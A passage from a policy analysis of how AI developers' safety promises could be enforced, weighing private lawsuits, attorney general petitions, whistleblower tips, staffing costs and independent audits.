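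The developer could replace the model during the 90 days and argue that the court has nothing left to order. The court should still be able to interpret the promise if the same wording governs the developer's later models.

Plaintiffs could demand money by threatening to delay a release, even though the law offers them none. A ban on early payment requests, like the one in the 2022 privacy bill, would only postpone these demands. The combination therefore also needs court approval of settlements, a ban on suits by competitors or groups they fund, and the same limits on emergency orders that were proposed for injunction-only suits.

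A right to sue after a refused petition would do little for the hidden-incident case. The engineer could petition and then sue, but only by giving up anonymity. A watchdog with only rumours could petition, be refused, and sue in the hope of finding evidence in the developer's files. Judges should dismiss such a suit before ordering any disclosure. Otherwise, a competitor could secretly pay the watchdog to sue and use the disclosure to search the developer's secrets.

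### Staff and technical expertise

The attorney general's office would need lawyers and engineers who can interpret frameworks and system cards, respectively. In the safeguard case, a specialist in testing models would have to judge whether the published results showed that the safeguard was in place. In the hidden-incident case, a security engineer would have to reconstruct what the models did from the developer's logs, and the office would need to store those logs securely.

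A rough estimate suggests a small team. The invented workload below covers both combinations.

| Yearly work | Lawyers' hours | Technical hours |
|---|---:|---:|
| 20 petitions | 1,600 | 800 |
| 5 serious tips | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| 4 court challenges to refusals | 1,200 | 200 |
| Total | 4,800 | 4,000 |

If each person works 1,800 hours a year, that is about three lawyers and slightly more than two technical specialists. Suing a developer would take many more people. California's complaint against OpenAI alone lists more lawyers than the screening would need. Lawsuits are the state's highest cost, so it would save the most by letting private groups handle some of them.

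A fee on large developers could cover the cost of the specialists, but hiring them may be harder. The state cannot match the pay at a frontier developer, and the best-qualified applicants may own shares in the companies they would investigate. The office would need rules requiring them to sell the shares or stay out of those cases.

Beri and Baker suggest that legislators could introduce whistleblower programmes gradually. An office could begin with tips about loss of control and skipped tests, and add tips about paperwork violations only if it had staff to spare.

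Independent audits could supply some of the missing expertise. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have an outside auditor check every year whether they follow their frameworks. An auditor with access to internal records might settle the safeguard case in an afternoon, though perhaps months after the release. Beri and Baker suggest that auditors may not need full whistleblower rewards, but an auditor hired by the developer has a reason to overlook wrongdoing because it hopes to be hired again the next year.
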